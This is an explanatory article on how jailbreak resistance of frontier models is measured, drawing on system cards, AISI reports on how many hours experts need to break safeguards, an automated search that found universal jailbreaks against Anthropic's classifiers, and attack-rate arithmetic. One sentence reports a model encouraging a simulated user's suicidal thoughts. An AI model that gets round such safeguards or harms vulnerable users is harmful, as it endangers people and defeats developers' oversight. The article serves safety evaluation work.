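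OpenAI reported a similar problem in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), stating that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. The blogger thezvi quotes the statement in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The system card was published only ten weeks after the Astra card. Robustness doesn't necessarily improve from one model to the next, and a buyer shouldn't assume that Astra's scores apply to its successor.

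### What Anthropic and Google report

In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model responds to prompts about its usage policy much as earlier models did. In late 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless replies to 99.78% of requests that broke the policy and wrongly refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These were mostly direct requests, which don't test whether a model keeps refusing when someone tries to jailbreak it. The 99.78% therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 97%.

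The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results with and without safeguards for cybersecurity ability, but not for jailbreak resistance. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests when neither model had safeguards, and that the two did about equally well with them. The safeguards seem to have offset the increase in ability, at least on the tasks tested.

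Google's figures are even harder to compare because its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated safety test results only as changes from the previous model, so readers couldn't tell how often the model failed. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how Google DeepMind uses automated tests and specialist red teaming, and assesses content safety and advanced abilities separately. Neither source gives a success rate for persona prompts.

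Even identical tests might not satisfy Anthropic. Business Standard reports that the company argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. *Persistent Personas?* supports this objection, since a model playing a witch in that study answered the same question differently early and late in a conversation.

An outside organisation can test every developer's model on the same questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything.

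### Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often reports how long its experts needed to break a safeguard. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them took more effort than before. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

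Those two findings are more compatible than they seem. If every system can be broken, good systems differ from bad ones in how long that takes. A jailbreak that requires seven hours of expert work will stop most casual users, who would otherwise copy a prompt from a forum, but it won't stop a determined group. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak, the next user needs only a few seconds.

The comparison also rests on one pair of models. Experts vary in skill and get better with practice, which would shorten the later search. Hours of work are a rough measure, but they are closer to what a developer needs to know than a percentage on a fixed list of prompts.

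In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), researchers at the institute reported that an automated search could find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had earlier withstood thousands of hours of human effort. The search triggered a great many warnings. The researchers concluded that defenders need to look for patterns across many requests, as account monitoring does.

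The institute also examined Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's findings on the model's alignment and on how well people can monitor its reasoning. The card's part on outside jailbreak testing covers SecureBio and the four private organisations. It gives no figure from the institute for the hours needed to break Astra's safeguards, so the figures of ten minutes and seven hours can't be extended to the newest models.

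### Why a rare success matters more in some domains

Suppose someone needs 20 forbidden answers to complete a dangerous project, and each attempt succeeds 2% of the time. They will need about 50 attempts per answer, or 1,000 in all, and the roughly 980 failures give a company watching the account many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works every time, they need only 20 attempts, and there are no refusals for the company to notice.

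OpenAI reasons roughly this way about biology, worrying less about a single reply that slips past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The argument depends on the attacker being a novice, since an expert who is stuck at one point may need only one good answer.

In cybersecurity, a single success can do more damage, since a working exploit is software that anyone can copy and run again. OpenAI therefore prioritizes reusable jailbreaks but also tracks individual failures that would help with an important step in a severe attack. By contrast, a persona that gets a model to swear or write a crude joke in 5% of attempts is a nuisance.

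Some serious failures involve no attacker. Llama, for example, encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts without a jailbreak. If a model failed this way in one of every 10,000 conversations with suicidal users, a million such conversations would produce 100 dangerous replies. Banning accounts would not protect these users, and a single reply can be enough to cause harm.

Low failure rates also take a lot of testing to confirm. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. Refusing that many independent requests would put the failure rate below about 0.04%, but only for the attacks tested.
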